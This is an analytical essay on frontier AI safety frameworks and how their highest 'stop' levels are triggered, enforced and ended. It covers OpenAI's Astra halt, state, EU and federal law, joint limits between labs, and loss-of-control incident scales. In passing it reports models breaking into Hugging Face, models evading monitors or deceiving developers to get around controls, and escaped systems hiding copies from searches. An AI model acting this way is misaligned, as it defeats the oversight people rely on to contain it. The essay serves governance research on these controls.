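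A company can avoid both problems by committing early to a procedure for ending a halt and settling the technical details later. It could promise that before work resumes, it will publish its standard, the test results and the failure rate it is willing to accept, then wait a set time for criticism. OpenAI disclosed the restart of its large run four days after it happened. Publishing the requirements two weeks before the restart would have lengthened the hold, but by less than the release had already been delayed, and people outside the company could have objected before work resumed.

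The best stop rule in this case is a much smaller one, in the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August. A serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Like the one-hour rule at the imaginary dam, this sets a deadline and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It also names the people who must act, and they can check afterwards whether they followed it. The clause for the highest level had no deadline or test, and it named nobody outside the company who had to be satisfied.

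Small stops of this kind can't replace the large one, because each deals with a single suspicious activity and a model that can evade the monitors may never set off the alert. The decision to restart a large run concerns everything the monitors might miss, so an outside opinion would be more useful there. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). If one of them had to agree before a halted run could resume, OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of whether it had met its exit condition.

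## Who could make the requirement binding

An action at the highest level is mandatory only if someone other than the company can enforce it. OpenAI's outside evaluators take part by invitation, and their disagreement alone can't keep a training run on hold. Official status doesn't guarantee the power to enforce either, since WHO can declare a pandemic emergency but can't make any state act on it. For AI companies, the enforcer could be a state attorney general, the European Commission, a future federal regulator, or a rival that has agreed to the same limit.

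### California's two words

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework. Companies' promises to follow their frameworks had been voluntary, and the law made them binding. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

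The law lets the company decide almost all of the framework's content. The company has to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, and the review of both before a release or extensive internal use. The thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a framework doesn't need a highest level. The company has to do what its framework says, which means it has to stop if it wrote "we will stop" but not if it wrote "we will consider stopping."

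OpenAI's halt clause was therefore enforceable in principle when Astra came near Critical in August, but the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that an instruction in a column headed "guidelines" was a commitment. The court would also have had to accept that the clause applied when OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model was Critical but hadn't determined that it was.

A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no waiting period. The Astra episode took 27 days, from OpenAI's first announcement to the release. A company in the same position could loosen its stop rule, release the model, publish its reasons afterwards and still meet the deadline.

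Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. A fine that small would hardly change the minds of the directors in the earlier example, who resolve in January to stop in June. A lawsuit might, because it would put the company's broken promise and internal documents before a court.

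The state may also be slow to learn that a model has reached the highest tier. A company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, but a model reaching the highest tier is not such an incident. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

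In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and compared the criteria with existing law. They point out that only one of SB 53's triggers, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, can apply without confirmed harm. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so that trigger is probably the only one that could have applied.

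### New York's regulator

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks. This leaves them the same choices as in California, and the penalties are similar too. An amendment set the maximum at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for any later one, in each case a tenth of what the original bill allowed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

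The main difference is that New York will have a regulator that can write rules. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed duties "without adequate specificity". The department could now make the duties more specific, for example by defining what a company must publish before it ends a halt. It is unclear whether it will, and as a regulator of banks and insurers it would have to learn a new field first.

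### Europe's duty not to proceed

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal stop rule. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they define "measurable" tiers for each serious risk, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. They then use the tiers or criteria, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

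Under Measure 4.2, a company may "only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The burden of proof is on the company, as under the one-hour rule at the imaginary dam. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, it must reduce them first. The code lists steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, "as necessary". But the company writes and applies the acceptance criteria, so it also decides what is necessary.

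The code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Read literally, this requirement means that a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define another tier above it, so no model can ever be at the end of the scale.

The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the fine could reach $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it has much less power over a model that an American company trains and uses only in the United States, which is where the danger from a Critical model may begin.

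### Whether penalties make frameworks vaguer

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the emerging consensus on frontier AI regulation centres on published safety frameworks. A law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules gives it a reason to write rules that are easy to follow.

The expected fine for departing from the framework is the fine multiplied by the chance that the attorney general can prove the departure. If that chance is 90% for "we will stop until the safeguards fail in fewer than one attempt in 1,000" and 10% for "we will stop until risks are acceptable", then with a fine of $1 million the vaguer wording lowers the expected fine by $0.8 million per departure, which gives the company little reason to prefer it. With a fine of $300 million, the difference is $240 million. Higher fines therefore make precise rules more effective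 but also make companies less willing to write them.

Recent events are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. A month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and two months later Meta replaced its stop rule. But Anthropic gave other reasons for its change, and OpenAI loosened its halt clause five months before California passed the law.

Vague wording also makes violations harder to report under SB 53, which protects employees working on serious risks if they report a violation to the authorities. An engineer can easily see that a run continued after the framework required a halt. If the framework requires only "acceptable levels" of risk, the engineer has to dispute a judgment by senior management, and may well keep quiet.

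The obvious remedy is for an outside body to set a minimum for what a framework must contain. The EU code does a little of this by requiring measurable tiers. Gomez and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on a single number. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, but incidents just below those figures can still be severe. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which combine several measures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. A minimum for halts could work the same way, with separate limits for how often safeguards fail and how quickly staff can cut off a model.

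### Three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Proposal | What the government could do | Trigger | Discretion |
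|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Block a dangerous model | A judgment that the model is dangerous | Wide, because there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse to approve a release | The planned release of any advanced model | Wide, but the company can't release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Stop a model in an emergency; require limits on how fast capabilities grow | "Serious and immediate danger" for the emergency power | Wide, since someone must judge what is serious and immediate |

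Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on July 23, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The introduced version would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The same official would license independent organisations to verify what companies do. The revised version would reportedly guarantee these organisations access inside the companies. This access would help the government notice a dangerous model, but without a safety standard a company can't know in advance which models the government will block.

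The SAFE AI Act's emergency power has a different weakness, which is that it could come too late. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the power as "targeted" and reserves it for a "serious and immediate danger". A capability threshold is useful because it gives a warning before the danger is immediate. On August 7, Astra was inside OpenAI's systems and had harmed nobody, so a regulator would have struggled to justify an emergency order. By the time the danger was plainly immediate, customers might have been using the model for weeks.

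The draft's limits on capability growth suit the highest tier better, because they could apply during training. The draft would also place government evaluators inside companies, where they could see a problem early. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to release in less than a month.

Other proposals have the same gap. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). California's November recommendations include an emergency shutdown power and a cap on AI that improves itself. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "danger" comes with a description of the evidence that would meet it. Whoever holds the power would have to decide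 under pressure what evidence is enough, as a volcanologist does when the official criteria are words such as "elevated".

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act avoids this problem because its trigger is simple. A company that wants to release an advanced model needs permission, as an offshore oil operator does. The act would have made the government review that OpenAI accepted voluntarily for Astra compulsory, and the government could have refused the release. But the approval is for release, so the act would probably not have stopped OpenAI from restarting its large training run on August 28.

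An approval requirement also depends on having enough people to do the reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier blueprint, concludes that such a requirement "binds in proportion" to the capacity of the agency that administers it. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and a review takes one team eight weeks. Two teams can finish 13 reviews a year, leaving seven models unreviewed. The agency then has to delay harmless models or approve some that it has barely examined, and companies will press for quick approval.

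If the rule applied only at the highest tier, few models would need the full review. A regulator could require approval for those and accept a notice for the rest. The regulator would need its own definition of the tier, because otherwise companies could avoid the review by rating their models lower.

Companies also try to influence what the law will require. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In his view, the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. In its policy, however, Anthropic favours letting third parties decide which safety arguments are good enough.

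### The joint limits proposed on November 30

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs bind one another by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise the limits over time. A lab could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Each limit would work as a temporary highest level.

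The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. The labs might agree, for example, that no lab will go below 6 until it has shown that its safeguards are adequate.

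Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of text. Labs that had reached the limit could continue the same kind of training that OpenAI put on hold in August. As with WHO's phase 6, the trigger would measure only something related to the danger, but here the companies could also increase the danger without changing the measurement.

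Perplexity could still be one measure among several. It takes little computation, and although it misses some abilities, a shared figure is more useful for comparing companies than private thresholds that each company defines differently. A joint limit would also need tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, and those tests are harder to standardise.

### Why a joint stop can hold when a lone one fails

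Two companies, A and B, each have a model at the highest level, and each can stop or continue. The numbers show how good the result is for A and then for B, counting both profit and safety.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A continues | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If companies A and B both stop, neither falls behind the other and both avoid the danger. If only A stops, B takes A's customers and A still faces the danger from B's model. If both continue, they race each other and the danger is greatest.

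A gets more by continuing whatever B does, 8 instead of 6 if B stops and 2 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2 each, although they would each have got 6 if both had stopped. A promise to stop from A alone wouldn't help, because B would still get more by continuing.

Now suppose they agree that each will stop for as long as the other does. Let d be the chance that B catches A cheating early enough to resume before A gains a lead. A then gets 2 if B catches it and 8 if not, so cheating is worth

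8(1 − d) + 2d = 8 − 6d

on average. That is less than the 6 it gets for honouring the agreement when d is above one third. If A also has to pay a penalty f when B catches it, the agreement holds when

d > 2/(6 + f).

A penalty of 4 lowers the required chance of detection to one fifth. Good monitoring and heavy penalties can therefore partly replace each other, but no penalty works without some monitoring.

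The companies' real preferences may be less competitive than this. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If they meant it, getting ahead while the other company stops might be worth 5 to them, less than the 6 from stopping together. Each company would then want to stop if it trusted the other to stop. If the chance that B stops is q, A does better by stopping when 6q > 5q + 2(1 − q), or q > 2/3. Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors make sense for a company with these preferences.

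Trust gets harder as more companies are involved. With five labs, each has to rely on four others. If each of the four is 90% likely to stop, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is only about 66%. A single lab outside the agreement could also undermine it by not stopping, so the labs would need to include every company close to the frontier or stop only while outsiders are far behind.

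### What the companies would have to check

The companies would first have to agree on what must stop. A rival could have called OpenAI's partial hold in August either a halt or a breach. Computing power is easier to count than capability. SB 53 already counts the operations used in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward a model's total, so a company cannot leave out later training. Inspectors could compare that total with records of a data centre's chip and electricity use.

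But computing records show only how much computing a company used for training, and a better method can produce a more dangerous model with less. Inspectors would therefore also need to test the newest internal models and talk to researchers. They would have to do this continuously, because inspections every six months could miss a large three-month training run.

Secrecy is the main practical obstacle. Anthropic has redacted key evidence from METR's work to avoid helping other developers, and competitors will be even less willing to open their records to each other. The companies could instead let one trusted inspector see all their records and publish only whether each company is within the limit. METR already works with OpenAI and Anthropic and might be able to do this for those two.

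Companies would probably also want a government's approval, since American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. A government could also bind labs that refuse to join and impose penalties, which a private agreement lacks. California could already impose a small penalty. If OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the same limit and inspector into their published frameworks, California law would require both to comply, and the attorney general could sue whichever company did not. Either could still withdraw by publishing a new framework, so the agreement would also need a notice period long enough for the other to respond.

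## Whether the highest level comes too late, and how it ends

The power to enforce the highest level achieves little if the level takes effect only after the damage. DEFCON 1 comes before the decisive act, since bomber crews at that level are still waiting for orders. On some disaster scales, the highest level comes only after streets have already flooded. On those scales, anything that people need time to do must happen one level lower.

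### Japan's level 5 is too late to leave

Japan introduced five warning levels for floods and landslides in 2019. The summer before, heavy rain in western Japan had killed more than 200 people, many of them in places that local hazard maps had marked as dangerous.

| Level | What residents should do | Weather agency's term since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow the forecasts | Early notice |
| 2 | Check the hazard map and the way out | Advisory |
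| 3 | Elderly people and others who need more time leave | Warning |
| 4 | Everyone leaves the dangerous places | Danger warning |
| 5 | Protect your life where you are | Special warning |

At level 4 the mayor orders everyone out of the areas at risk. At level 5 the disaster has begun or is about to, and going outside may be more dangerous than staying inside. Residents should then go upstairs, move to the side of the house away from the slope, or get into a sturdier building nearby. A town doesn't have to declare level 5, because officials may not know on a stormy night that a river has overflowed. The government therefore tells people never to wait for level 5.

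On Japan's volcano scale, by contrast, level 5 is the order to leave. Elderly people leave at level 4 for a volcano and at level 3 for a flood, so anyone who lives near both a volcano and a river has to remember two different levels.

In the first wording of Japan's flood scale, level 4 contained both an "evacuation advisory" and a stronger "evacuation order", and many people who received the advisory waited for the order. Level 5's name meant roughly "a disaster has occurred", which included no instruction. In May 2021 Japan abolished the advisory, so that level 4 had a single message, and renamed level 5 "emergency safety measures".

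Six weeks later, a landslide killed 28 people in the city of Atami. The authorities had issued a landslide alert corresponding to level 4 the day before, but the city stayed at level 3 until about half an hour after the first slide, when it went straight to level 5. Better wording helps residents understand an order, but only if the mayor issues one.

In late May 2026 the Japan Meteorological Agency put the level numbers into the names of its warnings. Its level 4 alerts used to have a different name for each hazard, and residents had to know that "landslide alert information" meant level 4. All are now called danger warnings, such as "Level 4 Landslide Danger Warning". The agency still describes the hazard and the mayor still decides on the evacuation, so the two can disagree, as they did in Atami. But residents can now see when they disagree, because the agency's warning has a 4 in its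 name.

### OpenAI's two signs of self-improvement

Self-improving AI makes timing harder because each improvement may bring the next one sooner. OpenAI defines two levels for this danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and either of two signs is enough to show this.

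The leading sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging sign is that a model causes an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace has to last "for several months".

OpenAI requires tighter security at High, and its halt clause applies at Critical. It writes that it will need to have made significant progress on safety research and security by the time a model reaches High, but it attaches no halt or deadline to that. Its halt therefore comes at the highest level, whereas Japan tells residents to leave at level 4, one below its highest.

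If AI progress is fast enough, even starting to build safeguards at High, one level below Critical, may be too late. Suppose the safeguards for a Critical model take four months to build, and the step from High to Critical would take ten months at the 2024 pace. At five times that pace, the step would take two months. A company that started building at High would finish two months after its model reached Critical, and one that waited until Critical would finish four months after.

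An OpenAI model has now reached High, the lower of the two levels. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from its research, each of which had taken its researchers hours or days. That was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High. Eleven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated that model High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

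That doesn't mean Critical is near. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its research staff. But a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed, and people still did nearly all the high-level planning. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

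The same post shows why halting a model may be the wrong response to self-improvement. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra on August 7, the computing power that models of that class used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Other models' use rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The danger in self-improvement is the pace of the whole laboratory's work, which hardly changes if researchers move their experiments from the halted model to another. This matters less for hacking, because the dangerous ability belongs to one model.

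### Checking the claim of three years

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that the lagging sign comes far too late. It took "several months" to mean six and assumed that progress would speed up to five times the old pace and then get no faster. It concluded that about three years' worth of progress would have happened by the time OpenAI had to halt.

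Six months at five times the old pace is two and a half years of progress. The post's figure is right only if it includes some of the time spent speeding up.

| Pace compared with 2024 | Time that passes | Progress at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 months | 15 months |
| 5 times | 6 months | 30 months |
| Rising steadily from 1 to 5 times over two months, then 5 times for six | 8 months | 36 months |
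| 5 times for three months, then 10 times for three | 6 months | 45 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months |

Even with the correction, the threshold comes too late. In OpenAI's example, a new generation arrives every four weeks, so six would arrive in the six months before the lagging sign was complete. Each would be more capable than the last, and OpenAI would have had only a few weeks to study it.

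The leading sign is supposed to prevent this, since OpenAI could in principle identify a model as a superhuman researcher in tests before the model had spent months speeding up the company's work. The post dismisses that sign because it applies only once a model is better than the best human scientists. The post also points out that OpenAI names no test for the sign, which is a more serious problem. If staff can't agree on whether a model is superhuman, they will wait for the lagging sign.

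The post also expresses doubt that anyone could measure a fivefold acceleration. It cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that better methods double the efficiency of pre-training, the first stage of training a model, every 4.5 to 14.3 months. But a fivefold acceleration would shorten that to about 0.9 to 2.9 months, well outside the original range, so it should be visible on this measure. A twofold acceleration would shorten it to about 2.3 to 7.2 months, which overlaps with the original range. A threshold of twice the old pace would come much earlier than OpenAI's, but researchers could more easily mistake noise for acceleration, or the reverse. The post's stronger objection is that recent gains have come mostly from later stages of training, which are harder to measure.

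As a replacement, the post proposes a halt when models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only category that no outside evaluator had tested. The post expects this threshold to leave about two years to prepare if the length of task that models can complete doubles every three and a half months. That is a little optimistic, because going from one working day to two working months is a factor of about 42, or 5.4 doublings, which would take 19 months at that rate.

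The proposal is a better warning than the lagging sign because it measures an ability before it has had months to take effect. But it would be expensive, because evaluators would need many two-month tasks and skilled people to complete each one to establish how long it takes.

### Anthropic's moving threshold

Anthropic uses the lower figure, twice the old pace, but has had trouble defining it. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised this threshold in April and July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

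Under the July wording, a model can cross the threshold in two ways. One is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is through a "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect the rate of progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

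Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double the rate brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic points out that making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic's threshold includes what the company expects, so Anthropic could declare it crossed before months of acceleration had passed. That is an advantage over OpenAI's lagging sign, but it also leaves more room for judgment, because two people with the same data can expect different things.

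The July revision also settled a harder case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate because the easy improvements had run out, but AI tools doubled it. AI would then account for half of all progress without raising the overall rate above its old level. Anthropic decided that this doesn't cross the threshold, since the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

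That is a fair reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement. It is less suited to the safeguards Anthropic attaches to the same threshold, because some of them guard against AI systems tampering with the evidence about risk, which could happen at any speed of improvement.

Repeated changes also reduce trust. METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in July, the month of the latest revision. A company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it seems to be trying to avoid crossing it, even if every change is an honest correction. Anthropic limits this suspicion by requiring its board to approve changes and publishing what it changed.

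It also writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. A framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 already has something like this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's "yellow lines" as early warnings and its "red lines" as marking unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. The yellow lines therefore call for action while there is still time to take it, although the framework is voluntary.

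### Scales for an AI that is out of control

Capability thresholds apply while a company still controls its model. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (July 2025), examined what would happen if the company lost control. It found "no clear thresholds" for when such an incident should start an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks also differed on how to escalate.

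Researchers have since proposed several scales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. Its levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" in which corrections no longer work and there are few ways left to contain the harm. The levels describe how far the loss of control has progressed, and the institute left concrete countermeasures to later publications.

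Like Japan's level 5 for floods, this highest level describes a situation where most useful actions have already failed, so anyone using the scale would have to act at level 4 or below. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, several warning signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm, but it is unclear whether one of these is enough. The July break-in at Hugging Face could be level 2, as an isolated incident, or level 4, because it harmed another company.

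Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, defines three classes by the response they justify. In Class 0, a response can stay within a single data centre. Class 1 justifies significant restrictions on networks or computing power, and Class 2 justifies an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, over a wide area. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose control of their future altogether, because the shutdown could itself be a catastrophe for billions of people.

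This makes the highest level unusually hard to declare. Calling an incident Class 2 means that a shutdown is worth the harm it would do, so officials can't agree on the class first and discuss what to do afterwards. Gruetzemacher wants extremely reliable evidence and approval at the highest political level, and admits that the evidence may not come quickly. By the cost-loss rule, a shutdown that would do a quarter as much harm as the disaster makes sense only when the disaster is more than 25% likely. If backup supplies of food, medicine and power cut the shutdown's harm to a twentieth of the disaster's, the threshold falls to 5%. He recommends such preparations partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown that they think people can survive.

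The best time to act is much earlier. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that the authorities can identify. Class 1 measures could work then but might fail once the system has spread.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado put most incidents through a series of checks, including a five-level severity scale. But three kinds go straight to other governments before anyone has confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. A developer who notices a theft will probably never see the harm that follows, so if the rule required confirmed harm, nobody could apply it in time.

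| Proposal | Condition for the strongest response | What it orders |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology, level 5 | Control has broken down and corrections fail | No specific action |
| Gruetzemacher, Class 2 | People are about to lose control for good | Emergency shutdown of infrastructure |
| Gomez and Machado, immediate triggers | Weapons help, stolen weights or lost control, before confirmed harm | International escalation |

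The immediate triggers are the most practical of the three. A phone call to other governments does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so an official can make it on weak evidence. But a call doesn't contain the danger, and someone would still have to decide on a shutdown afterwards.

### Who may lower the level

In October 2019, during Typhoon Hagibis, some Japanese rivers overflowed after the weather agency had lifted its highest warning for rain. The rain had eased, but water was still coming down from the mountains, and some residents thought the end of the warning meant the danger was over. Since 2020 the agency has instead announced a switch to a lower warning and told people that rivers may still rise. A rule for ending the highest level has to use evidence about the danger itself, which may last longer than whatever triggered the alert.

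Sometimes the highest level can end without anyone deciding to end it. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when share prices fall by 7% in a day. At the highest level, a 20% fall, they close until the next morning. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents in which AI systems trigger each other, because disconnecting the systems may be enough to stop the accident. He would still keep the restarted systems in a restricted mode until checks were complete.

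A timer would be dangerous against a system that resists control, since the system could wait for the measures to expire. In that case, Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because relaxing too early would bring back the original danger.

That evidence is hard to get. Suppose there is an even chance that a copy of an escaped system survives somewhere, and that a search finds a surviving copy 80% of the time. After one search that finds nothing, the chance that a copy survives is

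(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

A second empty search lowers the chance that a copy remains to about 4%, and a third to just under 1%. Officials could therefore write "three searches by separate teams" into the plan beforehand. These figures hold only if the searches are independent. A copy that can hide from one team's tools may also be able to hide from the other teams' tools, so the teams would need different methods.

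Who decides to end a halt matters as much as the criteria for ending it. An AI company could report that its safeguards work and let an outside body decide when to end the halt, as a dam's owner lets the emergency authorities decide when to end an evacuation. OpenAI made both judgments itself when it restarted its largest training run in August.

Under Anthropic's rule for delays while it leads its competitors, losing the lead is enough to end the delay. That is a reason to stop waiting, but it isn't evidence that the model has become safer. If Anthropic ends a delay for this reason, it should say so, because outsiders would otherwise assume that the danger had passed.

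### A highest level with no end

Officials are likely to avoid a level if they can't tell how long it will last. Let c be the monthly cost of a halt, T its length in months, and L the loss it would prevent. Declaring it is worthwhile when

p > cT/L.

If a halt costs $20 million a month and the possible loss is $1 billion, a two-month halt is justified when the chance of the loss is above 4%. If the halt might last two years, the threshold is 48%. Directors who see a 10% chance would declare the two-month halt but put off the one that might last two years, although the danger is the same. A stand-down rule can help, even without promising a date, by naming the tests that end the halt, so that staff can estimate how long passing them will take.

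If officials do declare such a level, people gradually stop paying attention to it even when nobody breaks a rule, as happened with the orange terror alert and with Watch in Hawaii.

OpenAI's Critical level may end the same way. OpenAI rates a model by what it can do, so better safeguards don't lower the rating. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol had both joined GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity. Unless OpenAI adds a higher level, its scale can't distinguish these models from a later one that is far better at hacking, and its staff may come to treat Critical as normal for a new product.
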